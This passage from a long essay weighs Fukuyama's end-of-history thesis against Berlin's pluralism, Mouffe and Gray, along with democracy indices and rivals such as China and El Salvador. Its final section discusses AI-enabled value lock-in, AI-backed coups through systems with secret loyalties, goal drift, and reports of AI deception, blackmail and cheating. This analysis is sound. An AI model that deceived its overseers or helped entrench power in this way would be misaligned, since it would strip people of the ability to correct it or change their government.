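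The difficulty is how high to set the floor. If it forbids only slavery, mass murder and the like, some non-liberal regimes will meet it, as Gray says. If it requires a free press and freedom of religion, Berlin is ranking these liberties above equality and belonging wherever they conflict. Kajornprasart (2012), in *The Positions of Berlin's Pluralism*, calls this kind of view "priority monism". A priority monist accepts that genuine values conflict but always puts a core group of compatible values first. Berlin's argument against perfect harmony doesn't refute this view, but he can't hold it and also say that no value has priority. Martins, who defends Berlin, observes that Gray and Strauss therefore agree that Berlin's pluralism can't consistently support a universal liberalism.

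Strauss also argued that if Berlin knows the limits of tolerable conduct only from experience, new experience may change those limits. Legenhausen suggests that an empiricist can distinguish acceptable variations in values from violations of basic norms, and accept that the line between them moves over time. Berlin could accept this, but the objection matters more for Fukuyama, because someone who accepts that the line moves can't claim to know that it has reached its final position.

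Strauss's third argument was that Plato and Kant would fail Berlin's test for telling civilised people from barbarians. This is the least troubling of the three, since a great philosopher can have intolerant politics.

Power Line's *Thought for the Day* (2023) reprints a broader complaint that Strauss made elsewhere, that "by virtue of being an -ism, pluralism is a monism". The logic is poor, because the theory that there are many values doesn't reduce them to one, just as the statement that there are many languages is not another language. But Strauss also thought that universal tolerance changes every culture it touches in the same direction, and this claim about effects is harder to dismiss. Children who learn that their religion is one respectable option among many may keep it, but they will hold it differently from grandparents who knew no other.

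In *The Spectacles of Isaiah Berlin*, Inbari (2006) calls Berlin a "soft-spoken dogmatist" and argues that honest liberals know they want their own outlook to prevail. He thinks liberals should stop being embarrassed by this. A liberal who takes this advice no longer has to pretend to be neutral, but he is then defending liberalism as a way of life and has to explain why it should prevail over other genuine ways of life.

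### Mouffe's conflictual consensus

Mouffe has a similar problem, although she rejects the search for a neutral framework. She argues that political adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality for all, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". Citizens may contest every interpretation of these principles but not the principles themselves, so the principles are in effect a fixed framework.

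Mouffe could answer that only the wording of the principles is fixed. In 1900 many men who professed equality for all saw no reason to let women vote. If the meaning of the principles can change that much, citizens who accept them have settled very little. But this answer is also consistent with Fukuyama's view, since he expects liberal democracies to go on trading liberty against equality. He regards their different choices as versions of one order, while Mouffe regards a social democracy and a free-market state as rival orders, so they may be describing the same countries and disagreeing about how many orders there are.

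Mouffe has a better answer in *Agonistics*, where she argues that other parts of the world may develop their own legitimate political forms without copying Western democracy. The conflictual consensus would then belong to societies with a particular history, not to humanity as a final order. But this answer is weak when people in another region object to their own institutions. If a region's laws make wives subordinate to their husbands, some of the wives will demand liberty and equality for all. Mouffe would surely want to support them, but she could then no longer treat those principles as merely Western.

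The German constitution illustrates how hard it is to keep a framework both firm and open to change. It forbids parliament to amend away human dignity or the basic principles of the democratic state. Yet its last article allows the people to replace the whole constitution by a free decision, and lawyers dispute whether a new one could abandon the protected principles. Mouffe leaves the same question open. If adversaries debated fairly and then voted to give up equality for all, she would have to either call the vote illegitimate, which would make the framework fixed, or accept that they may vote to abandon it.

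### Which kind of finality Fukuyama defends

Fukuyama mostly defends a framework, since his thesis is about the principles of government. In the 1989 essay, he argued that liberalism arose because religious societies could not agree on the good life and so could not keep the peace. This account is very close to the tradition of toleration that Gray prefers. Someone who believes it can accept that values will always conflict and argue that liberal institutions will last for that very reason.

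But Fukuyama says people will be content with these institutions because equal recognition satisfies them. This is a claim about what people need to live well. A devout woman may care more about her standing before God and her congregation than about equal treatment by the state. She can accept liberal institutions for the sake of peace, but they don't give her what she wants most. Fukuyama himself expects less of recognition in his recent work. Gray quotes him as writing in *Identity* that demands for equal respect are "unlikely to ever be completely fulfilled".

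Fukuyama also seems to doubt that a framework can survive on its own. In a 2006 passage that Legenhausen quotes, he complained that relativism had left people in postmodern societies, especially in Europe, unable to assert positive values or agree on "the substance of the good life". A framework alone wouldn't require such agreement. If liberal democracy does require it, then liberal democracy is partly a way of life, and Berlin's objection applies to that part.

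Critics can still object to the liberal framework alone, because it will make some ways of life easier and others harder, as the example of the Sabbath shows. Rawls accepted this, borrowing Berlin's view that every social world involves some loss. The losses don't show that another framework would be better, since it would have losses too, but they make it harder to claim that everyone has the same reason to accept this one. Critics can also ask which liberal framework is supposed to be final, since Galston's would leave Amish teenagers on the farm and Crowder's would probably keep them in school.

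### What would settle the matter

Gray said in the 2017 interview that stable and highly durable anti-liberal regimes would refute Fukuyama. Such regimes would count against Fukuyama's claim about where history is going. But a regime can last for centuries because its subjects are afraid or know of nothing else, so durability doesn't show that people have reason to adopt it. To refute the claim about a final framework, Gray needs a non-liberal regime that keeps the peace between different ways of life, meets his own minimum, and keeps the support of people who know how others live.

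It is hard to find out whether a non-liberal regime has its people's support. Outsiders can't tell a government that suits its people from one that frightens them unless the people can complain without punishment. Knowing whether people stay when they are free to leave also helps. So even a defender of non-liberal regimes has reason to want free speech and a right of exit, at least while gathering evidence. This seems a better argument from pluralism to liberal freedoms than the one from diversity, because it assumes only that people who disagree about the best regime want to know which regimes people can willingly live under. It doesn't assume that liberty outranks other values.

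Freedom to speak and to leave does not guarantee liberal democracy, however. People might have both freedoms for a generation and still choose to keep an established religion with real power, or a ruler they can't vote out of office. If several countries did so, Fukuyama would have to admit that more than one framework is unbeaten. Gray would lose much of his case if people with these freedoms nearly always went on to demand the rest of liberal democracy. Liechtenstein is a small piece of evidence for Gray. In 2012 about three quarters of its voters rejected a proposal to stop their hereditary prince from vetoing the results of referendums, though they could speak freely and could easily have moved to Switzerland. But Liechtenstein is tiny and very rich, and its parliament is elected, so Fukuyama could fairly call it a liberal democracy despite the prince's powers.

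## Whether a rival to liberal democracy has appeared since 1989

Gray thinks durable anti-liberal regimes would refute Fukuyama, and Fukuyama has said he would admit his mistake if China's model proved more successful. Both accept that events can bear on the dispute, but most events bear on only one part of it. A long fall in the number of democracies would count against the claim about where societies are heading, even if the new autocrats had no principle beyond staying in power. Only a rival that people elsewhere wanted to copy, and had good reasons to copy, would threaten the claim about the ideal. Popularity alone would not be enough, since fascism had many imitators in the 1930s. If people who had enjoyed equal rights freely gave them up and didn't miss them, that would weaken the claim about recognition most.

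### Two counts of the world's regimes

Two annual surveys supply most of the figures in this debate. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Freedom House, 2026) comes from an American organisation that has published ratings since 1973. Both describe the world at the end of 2025.

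| | V-Dem | Freedom House |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 35 closed autocracies | 88 Free, 48 Partly Free, 59 Not Free |
| Share of world population, in the same order | 7%, 19%, 46%, 28% | 21%, 39%, 40% |
| Direction | 44 countries becoming more autocratic, 18 more democratic | 54 countries lost points in 2025, 35 gained |
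| Length of the decline | The average citizen's level of democracy peaked in 2003 and is back to that of 1978 | 20 consecutive years in which more countries lost points than gained them |

V-Dem asks country experts detailed questions and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. More than 4,200 experts have taken part. V-Dem uses the same data to sort countries into the four classes. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the government. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair, while a closed autocracy doesn't let voters choose the executive in a multiparty election. The best estimate is 87 democracies, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because some countries are very close to the line between democracy and autocracy.

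Freedom House's in-house and outside analysts work with expert advisers to score each country from 0 to 4 on each of 25 questions, for a maximum of 100 points. Political rights account for 40 points and civil liberties for 60, but the two count equally when Freedom House decides whether a country is Free.

Freedom House and V-Dem can agree about what happened in a country and still classify it differently. Both report a sharp decline in the United States in 2025. Freedom House lowered the country's score by 3 points to 81 but still calls it Free. V-Dem's top class has much stricter requirements, and Nord and colleagues report that the United States dropped out of it for the first time in over fifty years, mainly because Congress had stopped restraining the president. US elections remained about as good as before.

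Population shares depend even more on where the lines between categories are drawn. According to Freedom House, the share of people living in Free countries fell from 46 per cent in 2005 to 21 per cent in 2025. India accounts for about 18 of those 25 percentage points. Its Freedom House score fell by 14 points over the two decades, but its reclassification as Partly Free moved more than a sixth of the world's population out of the Free category. Using V-Dem's classes, Our World in Data calculates that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025. India's 1.4 billion people also make up most of that difference.

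Much therefore depends on whether V-Dem is right to call India an autocracy. Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election, a result that sham elections rarely produce. But shortly before the vote, the tax authorities had frozen bank accounts of the main opposition party. Both facts are consistent with an election that was competitive but unfair, and people can reasonably disagree about what to call that.

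Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that the experts who rate regimes might have become more pessimistic while the regimes stayed much the same. Researchers at V-Dem replied that these indicators miss the methods modern autocrats prefer, such as buying up newspapers and packing courts. That is a good answer for Hungary, but experts may still have become more pessimistic about other countries.

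### What the decline does to the claim about direction

Freedom House has recorded twenty years of decline in global freedom, but the number of countries it rates Free has not fallen: it was 87 in 2005 and is 88 now. Most of the decline was in other countries. The average score of Free countries fell by 2 per cent, while that of Not Free countries fell by nearly 23 per cent. Of the countries rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 are now Not Free and only 9 became Free and stayed so.

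This pattern is awkward for Fukuyama. He expected the established democracies to last, and most of them have. But he also expected other countries to move toward liberal democracy, and the countries in the middle were about twice as likely to move away from it as toward it.

The economic part of Fukuyama's explanation has also done badly. Hungary and Turkey were well past his threshold of about $6,000 per person when V-Dem's experts judged that they were no longer democracies. China has passed it too, without holding a competitive national election. These exceptions are large, but a few exceptions can't refute a view that he called only weakly deterministic.

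Fukuyama's thesis looks stronger over a longer period. V-Dem counted only 36 democracies in 1975, fewer than half as many as today. Nord and colleagues describe the present wave of autocratization as worse than that of the 1930s in length, scope and magnitude. But according to Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, also observes that it is moving more slowly than the waves of the twentieth century and usually ends in less violence and less complete dictatorships. The number of countries becoming more autocratic fell from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, which may mean that the wave has peaked. The report warns against concluding this, partly because Russia and Turkey dropped out of the count only after their rulers had completed the move to autocracy.

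The record since 1989 fits a slow trend toward democracy with a long interruption, but it also fits a rise and fall with no trend. Twenty years is too short to decide between them, but nobody can now cite the recent direction of events as evidence for Fukuyama, as he himself could in 1992.

### Whether values are converging

If people's values grew more alike while their regimes diverged, one could expect the regimes to converge eventually. Fukuyama wrote in his 1989 essay of "the ineluctable spread of consumerist Western culture", a 
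phrase that The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* quotes. The best evidence on whether values are converging comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world similar questions since 1981.

Forking Paths' *The Great Global Divergence of Values* discusses a 2024 study of this survey by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that countries' values had moved apart. They used answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and chose 40 questions asked in every round. The countries' average answers became more widely spread on 27 of the 40.

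The overall effect was small, with a standardised coefficient of 0.17, but answers to a few questions about tolerance and obedience changed greatly. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. In their countries' first surveys, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest rounds, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

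The participating countries changed between rounds, which could have produced a false divergence, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on 33 countries that took part in each of three decades. Values in this group moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not measurably between the 2000s and the 2010s. The divergence seems to have slowed.

Some countries may also simply be changing later than others. If Western countries change first and the rest follow, the gap will widen before it narrows. One of the study's own examples fits this reading. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, where incomes had grown at a similar pace. The gap widened by half, yet Hong Kong had nearly reached Canada's level of twenty years earlier. Pakistan doesn't fit, since it moved the other way on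 obedience, and neither do the averages for Asia and Africa, which hardly moved on the most divergent questions.

In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the survey's value scales measure the same thing in different countries, and concluded that outside the rich democracies they mostly don't. A difference between two national averages may therefore partly reflect differences in how people understood the questions.

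But even a real divergence on these subjects would only partly weaken the end-of-history thesis, since a person can disapprove of divorce and still want to vote out her government. The findings count against the idea of a final way of life much more than against the idea of a final political framework, except on gay rights. A country that denies gay people equal standing has not accepted universal recognition, so its disagreement about private morality is also about the principles of government.

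### What people mean by democracy

Surveys that ask directly about democracy are more favourable to Fukuyama's view. When the Pew Research Center polled 24 countries in 2023, a median of 77 per cent called representative democracy a good way to govern, while a median of 26 per cent said the same of rule by a strong leader without interference from parliament or the courts. A median of 59 per cent were dissatisfied with how democracy was working in their own country, but they appeared to want it improved rather than replaced.

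Nearly everyone approves of the word "democracy". In a 2022 poll for the Alliance of Democracies, a foundation in Copenhagen, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents called their country democratic, compared with 49 per cent of Americans. When the World Values Survey has asked people what they consider essential to democracy, many have chosen things unrelated to it, such as people obeying their rulers. Helen Kirsch and Christian Welzel argued in *Democracy Misunderstood* (2019) that in many countries, strong support for democracy goes together with such authoritarian ideas of what it is.

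Surveys work better when they name the alternatives to democracy. Afrobarometer, a network of African survey researchers, did so in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023. Nearly four in five people rejected one-party rule, about as many rejected one-man rule, and two thirds rejected military rule. Yet 53 per cent would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. These respondents seem to see a takeover as an emergency remedy, as do generals who promise elections later, and such a remedy is not a rival principle to democracy. But after a few years it can be hard to distinguish from one. Mali's military rulers, who first seized power in 2020, dissolved all political parties in 2025.

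In a dictatorship, survey answers may be false as well as ambiguous. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) asked Chinese respondents directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90 per cent said they did. They then gave other respondents a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal an opinion about the Party. By comparing groups whose lists included a statement about supporting the Party with groups whose lists didn't, they estimated its support at between 50 and 70 per cent, which is still a majority and more than many elected governments have.

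### China

China is the most obvious candidate for a rival. In a 2018 retrospective, Fukuyama admitted that he had underestimated the strength of China's model, according to *Francis Fukuyama, trente ans après* in Revue Conflits.

Chinese leaders have been more careful about what they claim for their system than Soviet leaders, who told workers everywhere that the Soviet system was their future. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told his party's congress that China offered "a new option" to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. That December he assured delegates from foreign parties that China would not export its model or ask anyone to copy it. In a 2021 white paper, the Chinese government called democracy a common value of humanity, said that it has no fixed model, and presented China as a democracy of its own kind.

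The Chinese Communist Party paid for a school in Tanzania, opened in 2022, where the ruling parties of six southern African countries train their officials. The officials can learn there how a party keeps control of a state. But all six countries hold multiparty elections, and none of the parties has announced that it will abolish them.

China's official position, that each country should find its own path, is closer to Gray than to Lenin. This shows a weakness in the demand for a universal rival. If several orders can be unbeaten, as Berlin's pluralism allows, Fukuyama could be wrong even if no single rival suited everyone. Anyone who insists that a rival must claim to be valid everywhere has already assumed that some order is valid everywhere. But a local order must still be justifiable to everyone who lives under it, and a government that detains Uyghurs for their religious practice can't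 justify its rule to them by saying that countries differ.

Philosophers have made bolder claims than the Chinese government. In *The China Model* (2015), Daniel Bell, a Canadian who has long taught in China, defends a system that holds elections in villages and selects its top leaders by examination and performance. In *Against Political Equality* (2019), Tongdong Bai proposes a parliament with one elected house and one chosen for merit, and recommends it to all countries on Confucian grounds. Bai's scheme comes closest to what Anderson asked for, since Bai argues that it is better than liberal democracy and describes its institutions. But no state has tried it. It would also keep elections and most liberal rights, so Fukuyama might treat it as an amendment to liberal democracy.

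China departs from the theory where it matters most. Merit can justify a leader's promotion, but it provides no way to remove him if he turns out badly, which Fukuyama calls the problem of the bad emperor. China partly addressed this by limiting presidents to two terms, but its legislature abolished the limit in 2018. The model is also hard to judge from outside, because citizens can't safely criticize it. Some people still take the risk of dissenting. Freedom House recorded nearly 1,400 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, a small number for a country of 1.4 billion people but 45 per cent more than a year earlier.

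China has shown that a one-party state can run an advanced economy for longer than most liberals expected. This counts against Fukuyama's forecast that rising incomes would lead to democracy. It doesn't show that people would choose the Party if they could, because the Party has deliberately avoided a free vote on its rule.

### Religious government

Islam addresses all human beings, so an Islamic government can claim universal validity more easily than the Chinese government can. The Islamic State made this claim most openly. It proclaimed a caliphate in 2014, demanded the allegiance of Muslims everywhere and attracted tens of thousands of foreigners. By 2019 it had lost all its territory. Nearly every Muslim government and most Muslim scholars had rejected it, which matters more here than its military defeat.

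Iran is a more serious case because its institutions lasted. Its constitution gives final authority to a senior cleric but also provides for an elected president and parliament, so its founders evidently thought that divine authority needed some popular support. The regime has depended heavily on force, arresting more than 21,000 people in the crackdown after its war with Israel in June 2025. HeraldNet's *It’s a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (March 2026) mentioned Ayatollah Ali Khamenei among the autocrats recently removed from power and called the outlook for democracy highly uncertain. His removal alone is weak evidence about clerical rule, because a system of government can outlast its leader.

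Many Muslims want a government somewhere between Iran's theocracy and Fukuyama's liberal ideal. In a Pew survey published in 2013, more than 70 per cent of Muslims in Egypt and in Indonesia wanted Islamic law to be the law of the land, and majorities in both countries preferred democracy to a strong leader. An elected government that enforced religious law on believers would be a real alternative to the liberal framework. Whether it could be an unbeaten one depends on how it treats people who leave the faith or never shared it, and most versions treat them as less than equal citizens. Fukuyama was also right in 1989 that it is an alternative only for societies where most people are Muslims, but this limit matters only to someone looking for a single order for everyone.

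### Elected illiberal rule

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, announced in 2014 that he was building an "illiberal state". He named Singapore, China, India, Turkey and Russia as successful countries that were not liberal, and in some cases perhaps not democratic. Between 2005 and 2025, Hungary's Freedom House score fell from 93 to 65.

Elliott argued that a nationalist can't offer a better order for humanity, because his programme is for one nation only. Illiberal leaders have partly overcome this difficulty with a principle that they can recommend to every nation, that each should be governed as its majority wishes, without interference from judges or foreigners. Orbán's admirers abroad have taken it as a general principle. But it offers nothing to the minorities that exist in every nation.

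Nayib Bukele of El Salvador is probably the politician whom others most want to copy. His country used to have one of the highest murder rates in the world. Under a state of emergency that began in 2022, his government jailed more than one adult in fifty, and by its own figures the murder rate fell below that of the United States. Voters re-elected him by a huge margin in 2024, and candidates in several Latin American countries have promised similar crackdowns. In 2025 the legislature, which his party dominates, abolished limits on re-election. Many Salvadorans had good reason to want a change, because they had lived under gangs that liberal governments failed to control.

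Bukele therefore passes the first half of the test, since people elsewhere want his policies for understandable reasons. They want safe streets, but it isn't clear that they also want a president who can stay in office indefinitely. Fukuyama conceded in 2018 that he had paid too little attention to the impersonal, competent state that democracy requires. If El Salvador lacked such a state, it needed better policing and courts, which a liberal government could in principle provide.

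Illiberal rule is the weakest of the three candidates in theory, because it claims its authority from the democratic system it damages. A leader who says he governs because the people chose him can't use that reason to stop them from choosing someone else. Yet illiberal rule has spread the furthest. Electoral autocracy is the most common kind of regime in V-Dem's classification, and nearly half of humanity lives under it. Freedom House describes "zombie monitors", foreign observers whom autocrats invite to praise flawed elections. Autocrats would have little reason to invite them if they had a rival principle that people accepted.

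That sign of deference may be fading, since the number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Several of the new ones are military governments in West Africa, which don't promote a political principle for other countries to adopt. Voters have also removed some elected governments that were weakening their countries' institutions, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023.

### The same facts, read twice

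Fukuyama thinks these facts do not refute his thesis. Fakti.bg's *Франсис Фукуяма на 74* quotes him as saying that for more than thirty years he has looked for a system that would satisfy people better than liberal democracy. In Dalmia's interview with him, *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*, he maintained that history has a direction and attributed much of today's politics, including the German far right, to the struggle for recognition. On this view, populist voters are demanding the recognition that liberal democracy promised them.

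He also cites migration, writing in the 2018 retrospective that millions of people try every year to move to rich, stable and democratic countries, and that almost nobody chooses to go the other way. This shows that those countries are attractive, but not whether wealth, stability or democracy attracts people. Foreigners make up most of the population of the United Arab Emirates, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy. Many came from India while Freedom House still rated it Free. They can't usually become citizens, and many hope to go home, so the Emirates have not won their political loyalty. But migration for wages is no better evidence for Canada's government than for the Emirates'.

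In *Fukuyama and the Boredom of Stability*, Polo grants that Fukuyama's thesis was about ideas but adds that liberal democracy soon stopped being the only form of government that people regarded as legitimate. Azar Gat, an Israeli historian of war, argued in a 2007 article for Foreign Affairs that Germany and Japan had been efficient capitalist powers under authoritarian rule, and that they lost the world wars mainly because the United States was so much bigger. If he is right, Fukuyama mistook a military defeat for a refutation of authoritarian capitalism, and China is now a second test of that system in a much larger country. Gat's argument works better against the economic half of Fukuyama's thesis than against the half about recognition, because Nazi Germany would have failed by the standard of recognition even if it had won.

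Derrida's complaint about selective evidence is relevant again. Fukuyama said in an interview about his memoir that autocracies look very strong until they suddenly collapse. People might have said the same of American democracy in 2024, a year before the fastest decline V-Dem has recorded there. His answer is the headline of another interview, Dalmia's *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*. But if losses don't refute the liberal ideal, the collapse of an autocracy can't refute its ideal either.

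Freedom House's figures allow a fairer comparison because they apply the same rule to both sides. Of the countries rated Free in 2005, 87 per cent were still Free twenty years later, while 71 per cent of those rated Not Free were still Not Free. Free countries kept their status more reliably, even though those two decades were bad for freedom almost everywhere. However, one of the eleven countries that lost Free status was India, which has more people than all the countries now rated Not Free in Africa and the Middle East combined.

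## Whether advanced AI could make one order permanent

Fukuyama's critics have generally assumed that no political order lasts forever. Derrida remembered a dictatorship that had looked permanent eight years before it fell, Berlin expected each generation to have new needs, and the socialists Anderson wrote about could always wait another century. On that assumption, even a bad settlement would end eventually, because its rulers would die, their grandchildren would want something else, or a neighbour would invade.

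Some philosophers and AI researchers now argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. The result would be value lock-in, a state in which the values that govern the world stop changing for a very long time. If this happens, they expect it to come with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work people can.

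An order is final if people will never have reason to adopt another. Lock-in does not make an order final in this sense, because rulers could lock in one that everybody had reason to abandon. Even if a cruel empire lasted a million years, its survival would not show that its principles were right.

### Goals, guardians and power

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman claim that AGI would make lock-in technically possible, though they don't predict it. They argue that an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They define lock-in as a narrowing of the values that might come to guide the powerful, from many to only a few. According to *what is lock in*, Riedel had earlier used a narrower definition, which required a single decision-making agency at the highest level in the world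 with values that never change.

The mechanism has three parts, and the first is a way to store goals without decay. Founders of states die, and their successors reinterpret what they wrote, but a computer file can stay exactly the same if somebody keeps several copies and compares them. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and a yearly check restores whatever version most copies share. A majority of the copies will fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years if there are three copies, and about once in 3 million years if there are seven.

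This calculation holds only if the copies fail independently, which they wouldn't if they all shared a flaw or an enemy could reach them all. Keeping the text intact also doesn't settle what it means. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests storing the AI that understands a constitution alongside the constitution, so that later generations could consult the original interpreter, as if the US Supreme Court could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because the two men disagreed about what the Constitution meant less than four years after signing it. In 1791, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it didn't. A stored interpreter would at least give consistent answers, but they might reflect its own reading rather than the founders'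 intentions.

Next, AI systems have to keep pursuing the stored goals. In MacAskill's version, a government trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, then builds its military and police machines to obey that constitution and to prevent anyone from building disloyal ones. These machines would learn as they worked, so their goals might drift. To check for this, the government would periodically reload the original AGI to inspect the machines.

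Nobody yet knows how to give an AI goals this reliably. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei calls training "more an art than a science" and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have seen. He runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty. If the problem remains unsolved, an attempt at lock-in might fail, or it might lock in goals that nobody chose. Even a perfectly loyal inspector would face cases its makers had not imagined. For example, an inspector enforcing a constitution that protects "persons" would eventually have to decide whether an AI is one.

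The last part is enough power to stop rivals and rebels. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 demonstrators marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces, who had prepared to stop them, held back. Amodei fears that AI would free autocrats from this limit. Armed drones could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire, and a system that reads everybody's messages could find disloyal citizens before they found one another.

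Rivals with comparable AI could break this part of the mechanism, but a balance of power between states would not necessarily keep values open to change within them. Amodei describes a world of autocratic blocs that cannot conquer one another, each repressing a population that has no powerful AI of its own. MacAskill adds that two states could agree on a treaty and build machines to enforce it, or defence could become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving. A small group might also take over a free state. *Here Are The Pathways* considers AI-enabled coups a convincing threat, including coups through AI systems with secret loyalties, but notes that there is little empirical work on them.

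### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

MacAskill wrote his essay to answer people who think the effects of present choices will fade over long periods. He compares history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but that is no reason to think it will never settle.

MacAskill thinks history has kept moving partly because people die and can't determine what their successors will value. AI might change both. Medicine that ended ageing could keep rulers alive, or a ruler could leave behind a close imitation of himself. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People could also design their successors, because most of the minds in such a future would probably be AI systems, whose makers would choose their values. A dictator could then design subjects who admired him and didn't need to be watched.

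These technologies don't exist yet, so rulers would have to stay in power until somebody invented them. MacAskill thinks they could do this in stages, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government would secure its position for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on.

The lengthening periods alone would not make a government permanent. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every period, it would have less than an even chance of surviving seven of them, or about 1,270 years. If the risk halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. Permanence therefore depends on whether each period makes the next one safer. Past rulers rarely managed this for long, since their reforms, wars and heirs created new dangers. MacAskill expects better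 forecasting to reduce the number of mistakes, and expects technological surprises to stop once people have invented nearly everything. But the surprises would stop too late to help a government survive the transition, when by his own account technology would be changing faster than ever.

Lock-in could preserve liberal values as well as tyranny. MacAskill points out that the American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have shaped the very long-term future. This is the closest his argument comes to Fukuyama, whom he doesn't mention.

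### Conquest or competition

The American economist Robin Hanson had objected to an earlier version of the argument, which appeared in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he says that MacAskill confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any departure from them. In the other, many groups compete in a stable environment without any of them taking over, and the values that help a group survive and spread gradually become the most common.

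A conqueror could impose whatever values he happened to hold, whereas competition would favour those that led to large populations, fast growth or military strength. People who fear a conqueror will want to keep power dispersed, while those who fear the results of competition will want an authority strong enough to restrain it. Hanson warns that such an authority could itself fix values in place, and guesses that values would converge much faster under it than under competition. MacAskill accepts part of this in the book, where he describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in.

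Hanson also denies that immortality produces stable values. Cities, firms and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet they change what they pursue. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep altering it, and it stops working as everything around it changes. He doubts that an AI's values would form a separate component that engineers could hold fixed while the rest of the system learned. The technical dispute seems to me to depend on this point. If values and knowledge can't be separated, an AI that learns enough to govern a changing world will not keep the goals it started with. Periodic inspection by the original might catch the drift, but an original that knew less than its successors might not understand what they were doing.

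Hanson thinks a takeover would require one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on a single AI. He expects that a country with a small lead could make it decisive, because AI would be speeding up its own development. But he doesn't resolve Hanson's charge of confusion, since he concentrates on deliberate control and says little about which values competition would select. Hanson adds that any earthly empire would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That counts against the word "forever", but it would make little practical difference to anyone living under the empire.

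The distinction bears on Fukuyama, although Hanson doesn't draw the connection. Fukuyama's economic argument describes selection, in which competing states come to need educated people, who then demand a say in government. If machines did the work and the fighting, states would no longer need those people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments which no longer depend on their citizens' labour and taxes would have less reason to serve them. The pressure Fukuyama expected to favour democracy could then disappear or even reverse, without a coup or conquest.

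### Whether chatbots already narrow opinion

If AI is starting to entrench values, one might expect people's opinions to narrow as they use it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), is the most direct attempt to look for this. They suspect a feedback loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people, and then learn from what those people say next.

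The paper begins with a mathematical model in which a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, each using a stream of slightly inaccurate measurements. They tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The people treat this report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own beliefs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

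Whether the error grows depends on how much the participants trust each other. Suppose there are *N* − 1 people and one AI, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. One trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the product is below 1, the echo fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially and overwhelms the new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

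That threshold looks alarmingly low, but the model leaves out much of what stops such errors. Nobody in the model notices the double counting, runs an experiment that could contradict the consensus, or talks to anyone except the AI. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows. And the model concerns a question with a true answer, so it would apply to the conflict between liberty and equality only by analogy.

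They then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, including one that people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring. On every topic, the simulated group moved to an extreme position, near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Ginsburg, it started divided around the middle and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the experimenters had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and gave them no new facts. The result shows what the loop can do among language models told to defer, which is weak evidence about humans.

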